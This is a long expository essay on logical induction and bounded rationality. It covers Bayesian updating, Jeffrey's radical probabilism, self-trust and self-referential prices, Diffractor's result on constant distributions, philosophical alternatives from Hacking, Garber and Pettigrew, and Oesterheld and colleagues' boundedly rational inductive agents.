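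The method in *Universal Inductors* separates the effect of new theorems from that of further computation. Conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems listed so far is an ordinary Bayesian step. The distribution being conditioned also changes from day to day as computation continues, even if no new theorem has arrived, and that change is not a Bayesian step.

A fixed coherent prior could not replace these changes, because a reasoner who had one would be certain of every theorem from the start.

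The same difficulty arises in science as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. A strict Bayesian can't count old evidence this way, because a Bayesian has considered every hypothesis from the start and draws every conclusion from an observation the moment it arrives. A logical inductor can find new patterns in old data as more traders join, so Garrabrant and colleagues say it offers a weak solution to the problem. They add that the inductor finds its "theories" by brute force, going through every efficient method of detecting patterns, so it offers little insight into how a scientist thinks of a new theory.

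Philosophers had reasons to loosen Bayes' rule long before logical induction. The essay *Radical Probabilism* breaks the usual argument for the rule into its assumptions: beliefs are coherent at any one time, only observations change them, an observed claim X gets probability 1, and probabilities conditional on X stay the same. If P is the old assignment and Q the new one, then Q(X) = 1 and Q(Y given X) = P(Y given X), so Q(Y) must equal P(Y given X), which is Bayes' rule.

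The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose position gives the essay its title, kept coherence and rejected the other three assumptions. He was uncomfortable with raising the probability of any claim to 100%. Suppose you see a piece of cloth by candlelight, and your probability that it is green rises from 30% to 70%. You might not be able to put exactly what you saw into words, in which case you have no sentence to condition on. If you think the cloth has a 40% chance of selling if it is green and an 80% chance if it isn't, Jeffrey's method keeps these two figures and weights them by your new probabilities that the cloth is green or not. Your probability of a sale then falls from 68% to 52%.

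The jump to 70% can look arbitrary. A commenter on a talk published by Demski and Pace prefers an equivalent method, virtual evidence, in which you state how strongly the experience favours green over other colours. Here the odds of green go from 3:7 to 7:3, so the glimpse must be about 5.4 times as likely if the cloth is green as if it is not. In the talk, which Pace transcribed, Demski presents radical probabilism as a lesson of the logical induction result, though one that philosophers had reached earlier.

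A logical inductor departs further from Bayes' rule than Jeffrey did, because its prices on a given day are only approximately coherent. Some ways of changing the prices are still better than others. Huttegger argues, in a book in Jeffrey's tradition, that the core requirement of consistent learning still applies to learners with much poorer information than Bayesian theory assumes. For a logical inductor, the corresponding requirement relates today's prices to the prices it expects later.

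### Today's price and the expected later price

Suppose a detective expects the lab report on a murder to leave her either 90% sure or 30% sure that Miss Scarlet did it. If she gives the first result a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3, she must be 50% sure today, since 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. A Bayesian can expect to change her mind, but her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

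Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors. It uses a function f that gives a later day f(n) for each day n, such as 2n or 2^n, and is easy enough to compute that a trader can recognise the later day when it comes. For any efficient series of sentences φ_n, the price of φ_n on day n and the reasoner's expected value on day n for its price on day f(n) approach each other as n grows. The expected value, as defined earlier, is an average of the prices of sentences such as "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be above 1/2".

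For an unpredictable digit of π, the day-n price of "the digit is 7" is about 10 cents. Suppose someone will have finished the calculation by day f(n). The reasoner then expects a later price of about $1 with probability 1/10 and about $0 with probability 9/10. The price will almost certainly move a long way, but the average of the possible later prices is still today's 10 cents.

A trader could profit from a lasting gap between a sentence's price and its expected later price. Suppose φ_n costs 20 cents and its expected later price is 30 cents. The trader buys a share of φ_n and sells a package of sentences about the later price for 30 cents, gaining 10 cents. If the price of φ_n on day f(n) is 64 cents, the trader sells its share for that amount. Once the deductive process has established that day's price, the package the trader sold is also worth about 64 cents. The two amounts cancel whatever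 the later price is, so the trader keeps the 10 cents.

This argument requires the reasoner to assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own prices, including today's. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it does. For example, if the day-n price of φ_n is 75 cents for every large n, then the day-n price of "the price of φ_n today is above 70 cents" approaches $1 as n grows. The guarantee does not cover prices in a narrow band around 70 cents, but the width of that band shrinks to zero as n grows.

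### Trusting later prices

An average can be right even if the individual later prices are based on poor information. The self-trust theorem is a stronger result, about the cases where the later price is high. Roughly, the reasoner's present probability for φ_n, conditional on the later price of φ_n being above p, is at least p.

Suppose the reasoner gives φ_n a probability of 20% today, and gives a 10% chance to that probability later being above 95%. By the theorem, those cases contribute at least 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095, to today's 0.20. That leaves at most 0.105 for the other 90% of cases, so φ_n has a probability of at most about 12% in them. The reasoner therefore doubts φ_n today, but would accept a later probability above 95%.

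The exact theorem avoids dividing by the probability of the condition. It replaces the condition that the later price is above p with a weight w, which is 0 when the later price is p or lower and rises continuously to 1 as the price goes slightly above p. The expected value of w, counted only where φ_n is true, is at least p times the expected value of w, minus an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. If the reasoner thinks a high later price less and less likely as n grows, the error may be as large as the quantities being compared, and the theorem then gives no useful information about the conditional probability.

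The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar rule for people, the Reflection principle, which says that your present belief should equal your expected future belief. Critics replied that people sometimes have good reason to distrust their future beliefs. If you expect to be drunk tonight and confident that you can drive safely, you shouldn't share that confidence now. A logical inductor has less reason to distrust its later prices, because although they may be nonsense on finitely many days, no efficient trader can profit from their errors forever. The main exception is a sentence about the later price itself.

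### Sentences about their own price

Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents". Sentences like this, but with a 50-cent threshold, are why traders must react continuously to prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n on day n approaches 80 cents. More generally, for any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, the day-n price of "this sentence's price on day n is below p" approaches p. If the price of χ_n were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days n, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could buy them for a profit of at least 25 cents each. If it were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could sell them for a profit of at least 85 cents each. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents. The sentences are decidable, because a program can run the market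 up to day n and check the price, so each trade eventually settles and the trader can trade again.

Each χ_n is still true or false, depending on whether its price on day n was, say, 79.99999 or 80.00001 cents, a difference too small for a continuous trader to act on. After day n, anyone who can run the market program can find out whether χ_n is true, and its price then moves to $0 or $1. Over many days, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%. If the proportion settled at 90%, traders could buy every χ_n at about 80 cents and make an average of 10 cents on each.

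Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that you'll give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to think it false, and vice versa. By 10 a.m., your probability should be so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

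A second market with more computing time can do better. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample that uses a hard series of sentences of this kind about the weaker logical inductor's own prices. The stronger inductor can get them right on the same day because even traders with enough time to calculate those prices cannot exploit it.

Self-reference is also why the self-trust theorem uses a continuous weight. Let φ_n be "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, φ_n is false, so a reasoner that trusted that price and gave φ_n a probability of 50% would be making a mistake. A logical inductor avoids this mistake, because PA refutes every sentence of the form "φ_n, and my price for φ_n on day f(n) will be 50 cents or more", and the day-n price of these sentences therefore approaches 0. But given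 only that the later price will be very close to 50 cents, the reasoner's probability for φ_n is roughly 50%, because it can't tell which side of 50 cents the price will be on.

### Posting the limit from the first day

The reasoner expects its later prices to be better than today's, and the later prices lead to the limiting probabilities. It might seem best to post those from the start. No program can do so, because no program can compute them. But suppose an oracle supplied them, and the reasoner posted P∞(φ) for every sentence on every day. (This wouldn't count as a market under the original definition, which requires computable prices, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices.)

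The forum user Diffractor showed that an efficient trader could exploit this reasoner. The post, *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, covers any prices that never change. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can repeat the same profitable trade every day, so only coherent prices remain to be considered.

The coin-toss statements from earlier, which no axiom mentions, provide the branching set of independent sentences that the argument requires. Level 1 has the sentences "the first toss is heads" and "the first toss is tails", level 2 has one sentence for each of the four results of two tosses, and level m has 2^m sentences. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, and the deductive process never rules out any sentence at any level.

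The trader goes through all these sentences in order. Each day, it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next sentence. Prices never change, so each sale returns exactly the dollar that the trader spent. It is therefore never more than $1 behind. The following table shows its net worth if every sequence of tosses has the price it would have for a fair coin and every toss in fact comes up heads:

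| Day | Sentence held | Price | Shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | 2 | +$1 |
| 2 | T | 1/2 | 2 | −$1 |
| 3 | HH | 1/4 | 4 | +$3 |
| 4 to 6 | HT, TH, TT | 1/4 | 4 | −$1 |
| 7 | HHH | 1/8 | 8 | +$7 |
| 8 to 14 | the other seven | 1/8 | 8 | −$1 |

At level 10, the trader is $1,023 ahead on one day and $1 behind on the other 1,023. Its net worth never falls below −$1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the prices.

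The prices don't have to match a fair coin. The prices at level m always add up to $1, so at least one of the 2^m sentences costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars, and the trader buys at least 2^m shares of it. The trader's gains are also unbounded within a single world, the one where each toss gives whichever result makes the sequence so far cheaper. The price of that sequence at least halves with every toss, so the trader's gains in that world have no upper bound.

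The trader stakes the same dollar each time, and its possible gains grow only because the sentences get cheaper. It also obeys the rules for traders. If a sentence at level m has price q, an order for 2^m/max(1, 2^m × q) shares is continuous in q, costs at most $1 and buys at least 2^m shares whenever q is 2^(−m) or less.

The post also builds such a tree in the language of PA, from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A comment under *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* points out that some branches of this tree are impossible. For example, if PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent, then so is PA, which rules out any branch where the stronger theory is consistent and PA is not. The comment suggests using self-referential sentences instead, in the style of Gödel's, that remain independent whatever the truth values of the earlier sentences.

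### Why moving prices protect a logical inductor

The same trader can't exploit a real logical inductor, because the trader isn't guaranteed to get its dollar back. If it buys 1,024 shares for $1 and the price halves overnight, it recovers only 50 cents. Small losses like this can add up without limit.

The trader could avoid them if it knew when each price had nearly settled. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence in the tree and each margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit. The trader could wait for that day before each purchase, choosing margins so that price changes cost it at most 50 cents on the first purchase, 25 cents on the second, and so on. Its total loss would stay below $2 and its possible gains would be unlimited, so it would exploit the market. Therefore, no such program can exist. The earlier proof that prices have no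 computable settling time depended on telling theorems from non-theorems, but this one works even for coin tosses that appear in no theorem.

### Whether the criterion is too strict

A trader can exploit the limiting probabilities even though they are coherent. At fixed coherent prices, every trade has an average value of zero if we weight the completions by those prices. The trader wins a lot in a few worlds and loses a little in many others. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* concludes that the criterion combines two requirements. Prices must not give a trader a gain in every plausible world, and they must not be far too low for anything that might turn out to be true. P∞ meets the first requirement but fails the second.

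The post suggests that the second demand is too strict. In the world that follows the cheapest path, the opening sequences have prices that shrink to zero. By uniform non-dogmatism, no program can print that path, since the prices would otherwise stay above some positive number. It may be unreasonable to demand protection against a world that nobody could describe. The post therefore proposes two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation:

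- The worlds in which the trader has unlimited gains must together have positive probability.
- The trader's net worth in some world must grow towards infinity and stay high, instead of returning to −$1 after every peak.

The limit still fails if we add only the probability requirement and measure probability by P∞. The trader buys every sentence in the tree, so it has unlimited peaks in every world whose opening sequences have prices that approach 0. Each of these worlds has probability 0, but a fair coin gives the set of them probability 1, because only countably many sequences can keep a positive price. P∞ dominates the fair coin's distribution, so it gives the set positive probability.

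Requiring steady growth alone also seems to fail. The comment under *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* sketches a trader that buys φ₁, then "φ₁ and φ₂", then "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", and keeps them all. It spends 50 cents on the first, 25 cents on the second and so on, picking the sentences so that each amount buys at least one share. If all the sentences are true, the trader has at least 100 shares after 100 purchases, for less than $1. When a conjunction is too expensive, the trader sells it back at the same price and tries another. The commenter says the remaining work of making these choices continuous is routine, but doesn't do it.

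Fixed coherent prices do pass if exploitation requires both conditions at once. Suppose a trader never risks more than $1, and its net worth grows towards infinity in worlds with a total probability of 10%. On some day it must be more than $100 ahead in worlds with a total probability of at least 5%. Its average net worth that day is then at least 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $1, or $4.05. But at fixed coherent prices the average is always zero, so no such trader exists.

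### A weaker criterion for every deductive process

Researchers have described a weaker criterion of this general kind in online discussions, but they have not published a definition or a proof. Under it, a trader must in some sense really make the money, and some constant prices are acceptable. They credit Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof that the weaker and original criteria are equivalent when they must be met for every deductive process.

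The original criterion concerns one deductive process at a time. A universal version would apply to a method that produces prices from any process's lists of theorems as they arrive. The construction with MarketMaker and TradingFirm is such a method. Posting the limits for PA from the first day doesn't qualify, because it works only if one knows in advance which theorems the process will list. If the process listed different ones, the prices would be wrong and would never change.

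According to the informal account, any universal method that meets the weaker criterion also meets the original one, whether or not a program can carry it out. The rough reason may be that, if the deductive process can be anything, it might reveal the coin tosses along the cheapest path one by one. That would leave only the one strange world in which the trader gets rich, and the trader's paper gains would become real.

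Another informal description, stated to be only approximate, is that the two criteria coincide whenever the prices are computable, which is a different condition. The theorem's exact assumptions will remain uncertain until it is published. If either version is right, weakening the criterion would make the limiting probabilities acceptable as fixed prices for one known theory, but it would not give a bounded reasoner a new method that works for all theories.

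## Is this the right standard for a bounded reasoner?

Coherence is too strict a standard for a reasoner that has not found every proof. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can achieve it for the language of arithmetic. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities for PA to any accuracy. We could then go through all the sentences in order, accepting each sentence or its negation so that the conjunction of everything accepted always had positive probability. At least one of the two choices always keeps it positive, and the program would find such a choice by calculating more and more accurately. The accepted sentences would form a completion of PA, which no program can produce.

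A standard that programs can meet therefore has to be weaker than coherence. The case that Garrabrant and colleagues make for theirs has four steps:

1. A reasoner's probabilities should not let a bettor who risks a limited sum win an unlimited one.
2. For a reasoner with limited time, only bettors with efficient strategies count.
3. A reasoner that meets this one requirement also has coherent limits, good calibration and well-founded trust in its later probabilities.
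4. So the requirement captures part of what good reasoning about logic is.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is unsure about logic. They designed their algorithm to have just two of them (a program can run it, and no efficient bettor can exploit it) and proved that ten others follow. They compare this to the classical Dutch book argument, where a ban on sure losses yields the laws of probability. Their algorithm lacks three of the remaining five properties (Gaifman inductivity, efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision), and they consider it unclear whether it has the other two.

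### Losing bets and being wrong

Someone who never bets might ask why hypothetical losses should affect what they believe. One answer is that the losses indicate inaccuracy. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) discusses the Dutch book argument alongside James Joyce's 1998 argument, which doesn't mention money. On Joyce's view, your probabilities are irrational if some alternative would be closer to the truth whatever the truth is.

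Suppose we measure the error of a probability by its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. The person who gave 0.51 to both S and "not S" has a total error of 0.49² + 0.51², or 0.5002, whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to both would reduce the total error to 0.5, a tiny improvement but a certain one. Pettigrew cites theorems showing that the probabilities that can be improved in this way, whichever sentences are true, are exactly those open to a Dutch book.

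Accuracy and exploitation are linked in a similar way. Suppose an efficient program gives a sentence probability q when the market price is p, and a trader buys q − p shares. Once the sentence settles, the trader's gain is half the difference between the market's squared error and the program's, plus half of (q − p)². For example, if p is 0.2, q is 0.5 and the sentence is true, the trader buys 0.3 shares for 6 cents and gains 24 cents. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.25, so half their difference accounts for 19.5 cents of the gain, and half of 0.3² accounts for the other 4.5 cents.

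So if the program's lead in accuracy keeps growing, the trader's winnings grow at least half as fast. The trader can exploit a reasoner that keeps falling further behind an efficient forecaster, as long as sentences settle quickly enough for the trader to limit its risk. This seems a good reason to care about a reasoner's betting losses even if nobody bets against it.

But this justification covers only sentences that are eventually proved or disproved. If PA is consistent, a limiting probability of 0.999 for "PA is consistent" is more accurate than 0.7, but no trader can exploit the difference. For independent sentences, the betting test can show that prices are inconsistent with each other, but it can't show that they are close to the truth.

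### Which bettors count

Hacking had already proposed a Dutch book test with a weaker bookie in 1967. According to Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, his idea was that you can't be blamed for losing to a bookie who knows all of logic, but you are at fault if you lose to one who knows no more than you do.

Logical induction limits the bookie by how fast its program runs, rather than by what it knows. A logical inductor for PA must use more computing time than any single bookie it faces, so the standard may look too easy.

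The gap between the reasoner's running time and its competitors' can sometimes be small. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that chooses among options instead of pricing every sentence. The agent needs only its competitors' time limit per round multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the agent cannot succeed within the same time limit as its competitors.

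The construction also works for classes of traders other than polynomial-time ones, and the argument gives no reason to prefer polynomial time. The criterion is therefore a family of standards, one for each class of traders, and none of them is uniquely rational.

A person with a fixed computer and deadline would want to know the best anyone could do with them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that the theory gives no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs. It suggests improving the theory by adding both.

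### Guarantees without a date

The third step rests on proofs, so the dispute is about how much the proved properties matter. Only a method that would go on forever can violate the criterion, because any finite run of prices can begin a logical inductor. A person's estimates over a lifetime therefore cannot violate it, however bad they are.

Coherence in the limit is the weakest part of the evidence, because much cruder methods achieve it. Mercier and colleagues describe one that goes back to the logician Solomon Feferman. It takes the sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can approximate the result by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices when it finds a refutation. In the limit this gives a completion of PA, a coherent assignment whose only probabilities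 are 0 and 1. To get probabilities in between, one can build several completions from different starting points and average them with weights such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that a probability defined as a limit of this kind is as useless to finite beings as one that no formula of arithmetic can define, because the reasoner cannot tell at any finite step how far its current guess is from the limit, or even whether the guess is too high or too low. They also consider the reply that statisticians rely on limits all the time. They answer that statistical theory usually gives the rate at which an estimate improves as the sample grows, and that sensible scientists trust the estimate only when that rate is reasonable.

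They do not discuss logical induction, but their objection applies to its limiting probabilities, which have no computable rate of convergence either. The best answer is that a logical inductor also has good properties before the limit. Nothing in Feferman's method makes it give each possible value of an unpredictable digit of π a probability of 1/10 while the digit is unknown, but a logical inductor must do so for late enough digits. These results concern probabilities that the reasoner has when it needs them, so they support the third step better than coherence does. However, they don't provide a way to check whether a given digit is late enough.

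Garrabrant and colleagues accept this criticism and call their account theoretically interesting but impractical. To test whether its approach could still be useful, they propose choosing a narrow subject and a limited set of very fast traders, then searching for approximately stable prices by gradient descent, a standard method that improves a solution in many small steps. The experiment would show whether the resulting program learns to respect logical patterns in practice. They did not run it, and its outcome does not follow from any of their theorems.

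### Choosing what to think about

The conclusion in the fourth step covers only part of good reasoning, and the missing part includes much of what mathematicians do. In the comments under Yuan's essay, David Corfield objects that the theory offers very little insight into how a mathematician forms a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. He thinks this is one of the most interesting questions in the field.

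Corfield follows the mathematician George Pólya, who gave a large role to analogy. One of Pólya's examples is Leonhard Euler's calculation of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. The function (sin x)/x equals 1 − x²/6 plus terms in higher powers of x, and it is zero at π, 2π, 3π and so on, and at their negatives. Euler treated it as if it were a polynomial, which one can write as a product with one factor for each zero:

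(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)...

Multiplying this out gives −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π² as the coefficient of x². It must equal −1/6, so the sum is π²/6. Karl Weierstrass later proved the general theorem that justifies treating such functions this way. Corfield asks what about the resemblance to polynomials made Euler's guess reasonable at the time.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor does learn from analogies in one sense. Suppose an efficient program can list two series of hard sentences, each about a different subject, and corresponding sentences usually have the same truth value. The day-n prices of corresponding sentences will then approach each other, except where different prices would predict the truth better. Benson-Tilsen added that if mathematicians make creative leaps by some mental procedure, a polynomial-time trader can presumably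 use it too, and the prices must become at least as accurate as the procedure's predictions.

The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as two matching lists of sentences. The reply about creative leaps avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't explain what Euler noticed. It guarantees only that the reasoner will eventually do as well as Euler on some endless series of questions. Yuan responded that how people use analogy is probably a matter for cognitive science, while the theory is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

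Even an ideal mathematician with limited computing power would have to decide what to use it on. Garrabrant and colleagues address this problem only with a suggestion they call purely speculative. A separate program working on Goldbach's conjecture could use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts were likely to be relevant, and could sometimes decide to train the inductor further.

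The argument as a whole therefore supports the criterion as a test that a good method should pass, at least for sentences that eventually settle. If a method fails there, some efficient strategy can keep winning bets against it by exploiting patterns the method misses. Passing is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, since a method can pass and still be wrong about every question anyone will ever ask it.

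### Coherence over what one has worked out

Hacking's alternative keeps the laws of probability but applies them to a larger set of possibilities. A world is personally possible for you if you have not yet ruled it out by observation, calculation or other thinking. You are irrational only if your probabilities guarantee a loss in every personally possible world.

Pettigrew, who develops this approach, uses an example to show how the requirements grow. In it, you assign probabilities to three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B".

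- If you haven't noticed how the three are related, all eight combinations of true and false are possible for you. Any three probabilities are then allowed, even a probability for C that is lower than the one for A.
- Once you notice that C means "A or B", four combinations remain. P(C) must now be at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum.
- Once you also learn that A and B exclude each other, three combinations remain, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

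The plausible worlds of logical induction play a similar role, since each new theorem removes some of them. But a logical inductor may break Hacking's rule on any particular day, although the rule applies at every moment. The rule does, however, permit any probability for a digit of π that nobody has calculated, as long as the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

Ellery Eells objected that the rule excuses too much. If a bookie may use only what you know, you count as rational whenever you are unaware of your own inconsistency, however obvious it is. Skipper and Bjerring agree, because nothing in Hacking's account requires a person to draw even the simplest inference.

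Pettigrew answers a related complaint, that it is empty to require certainty about whatever is true in all your personally possible worlds. Someone who has derived many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p" has ruled out every world in which it fails. If a lapse leaves them only 50% sure of it, they break the rule. This reply shows that the rule has some content, but Eells's objection concerns someone who never did the derivation.

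For that case, Pettigrew uses Good's 1967 theorem that, by your own estimate, information that takes no resources to get never makes your decisions worse on average. If thinking took no time or other resources, you should therefore keep thinking before you decide, so logical omniscience remains the standard for an ideal reasoner without limits. For the rest of us, ignorance is open to criticism when the expected benefit of more thought outweighs the resources it would use. The logical induction criterion includes no such comparison.

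Pettigrew's rules do not by themselves produce limiting probabilities. Suppose a program starts with a fixed prior over all assignments of true and false and conditions it on each new theorem of PA. As with the universal semimeasure M, the prior gives the completions of PA a total probability of 0, and no general theorem guarantees that the conditional probabilities converge.

### Implications as separate statements

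In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber allowed a reasoner to learn logical facts while keeping the laws of probability unchanged. The reasoner considers only the sentences that matter for the problem. For any two of these, H and E, Garber adds a basic statement, "H entails E". This statement has no internal structure in the formal system, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1 until the reasoner learns whether it is true.

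Take H to be Einstein's theory and E the known facts about Mercury's orbit, which are already certain. Suppose the reasoner gives these four combinations the following probabilities:

| | "H entails E" true | "H entails E" false |
|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The probability of H starts at 0.3. When the reasoner learns that H entails E, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. E was certain throughout, so the whole increase comes from learning a logical fact.

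Skipper and Bjerring report Eells's criticism of this method too. The reasoner's language still contains every combination of its basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", and Garber's reasoner has to be certain of every tautology among them, including extremely complicated ones. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss consequences because their capacity to reason is limited, and a smaller vocabulary doesn't represent that limit.

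If the problem involves finitely many sentences, the reasoner has only finitely many entailments to learn. Once it has learned them, its probabilities stop changing and are coherent for those sentences. But the reasoner chooses the initial probability of each entailment, so Garber's method gives no reason to prefer 1/10 to 9/10 as the probability that an unknown digit has a particular value.

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a paper about reasoning with limited resources. His approach is also local. The reasoner assigns probabilities to a finite collection of sentences, and these need to respect only the logical relations it can establish within that collection. Each such assignment is coherent in this limited sense, but a larger collection can reveal conflicts that force it to change. Gaifman treats these local assignments as basic, rather than a limit that they all approach.

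### Counting steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring show that requiring people to respect only obvious implications is not a stable compromise between Garber and Hacking if the requirement applies to the worlds a person considers possible. When B follows from A by a long proof, each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by an obvious step. In a world where A is true and B is not, at least one of those steps must therefore lead from truths to something that is not true. The requirement excludes this world and, by the same argument, every other world where a consequence of what is true there is not itself true.

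Their solution leaves the worlds unrestricted and describes what a person could infer with limited effort. The model has a list of permitted rules, such as inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and a number n of steps the person can carry out. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to a world whose only listed truths are "A" and "if A then B", and 0.4 to a world that lists none of these three sentences. The person's present probability for "B" is 0. After one step it can be 0.6, because "B" is one step away in the first world.

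This model captures limited but real competence. It also specifies how much work each inference takes, which the logical induction criterion does not do. But it represents only what follows from accepted sentences by the rules. If a proof about a digit of π takes a million steps and the person can do only fifty, the model gives no reason to assign a probability of 1/10.

If n grows without limit and the rules are complete, the person can become certain of every tautology, but the resulting probabilities still need not be coherent. An inconsistent world implies both A and "not A", so it counts towards both, and an incomplete world may imply neither. The probabilities of A and "not A" can therefore add up to more or less than 1.

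Other philosophers attribute the failure to how a mind stores what it knows. Elga and Rayo, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), represent one state of mind by several probability assignments, each governing a certain kind of choice. A person might confirm at once that 7 times 13 is 91 but hesitate when asked whether 91 is prime. The theory requires coherence only locally, not across the whole mind.

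The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed a related strategy that combines such fragments with ignorance about language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows how warm it is but not what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" stands for. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the combined strategy fails. It does seem hard to extend to the digits of π, since one can understand every word in a question about them and still not know the answer. These accounts describe how knowledge is divided at a given time, so they have no limiting probabilities.

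### Learning to choose

An agent that follows the suggestion in *Math for AI safety* and tracks the price of "the opponent cooperates" still has to decide how to act on that price. Oesterheld and colleagues report that the obvious rule, choosing the option with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor, fails. If the agent expects an option to be worth nothing, it never tries it and so never finds out if it was mistaken. The price of "I take this option" then shrinks towards zero, and prices conditional on taking it have no guarantee. Occasionally choosing at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it.

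They therefore give up probabilities for sentences and start from choices. In each round, an agent sees a set of options, picks one, estimates its reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

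- Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure 40 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if binary digit number 2^t of π is 1. If nobody can efficiently predict these digits, about half the tickets pay. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. Testing it earns 50 cents on average, so its record improves, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents, and by the same argument at least 49.9 cents. Since the agent may not overestimate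 on average, it must earn about 50 cents a round, which it can do only by taking the ticket almost every time.

The construction resembles TradingFirm but uses an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each round, and none may bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and keeps the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, for example 1/(t × i²) dollars to hypothesis i in round t. Over time, each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so it can afford to try again after failures. The total paid to all hypotheses in a single round shrinks toward zero and is about 1.6 cents in round 100, so the allowances don't distort the average estimate.

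The criterion also handles choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and always chose the best option would contradict itself, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents in nearly every round, because the second option has never paid anything when the agent took it, and only rewards the agent receives count.

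This reliance on received rewards removes a difficulty in the first step of the case for logical induction. Every gain is one that an agent has actually received, so nobody has to count profits in worlds that may not be real. But the theory gives an agent no guidance about "PA is consistent" unless the environment provides rewards based on that sentence.

The other weaknesses remain. The guarantees hold only on average in the long run, so they allow any finite number of bad choices. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, not how its choice affects later rounds. When two such agents play a game against each other, the criterion does little to determine the outcome. They can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but they can also approach almost any other pattern of play that gives each agent more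 than it could guarantee on its own.

The agent's estimates need not converge either. If the best option pays 60 cents in every round, the agent may still estimate $1 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because the average error still goes to zero. There are then no limiting probabilities to test for coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors. They also conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors by adding random or pseudorandom choices.
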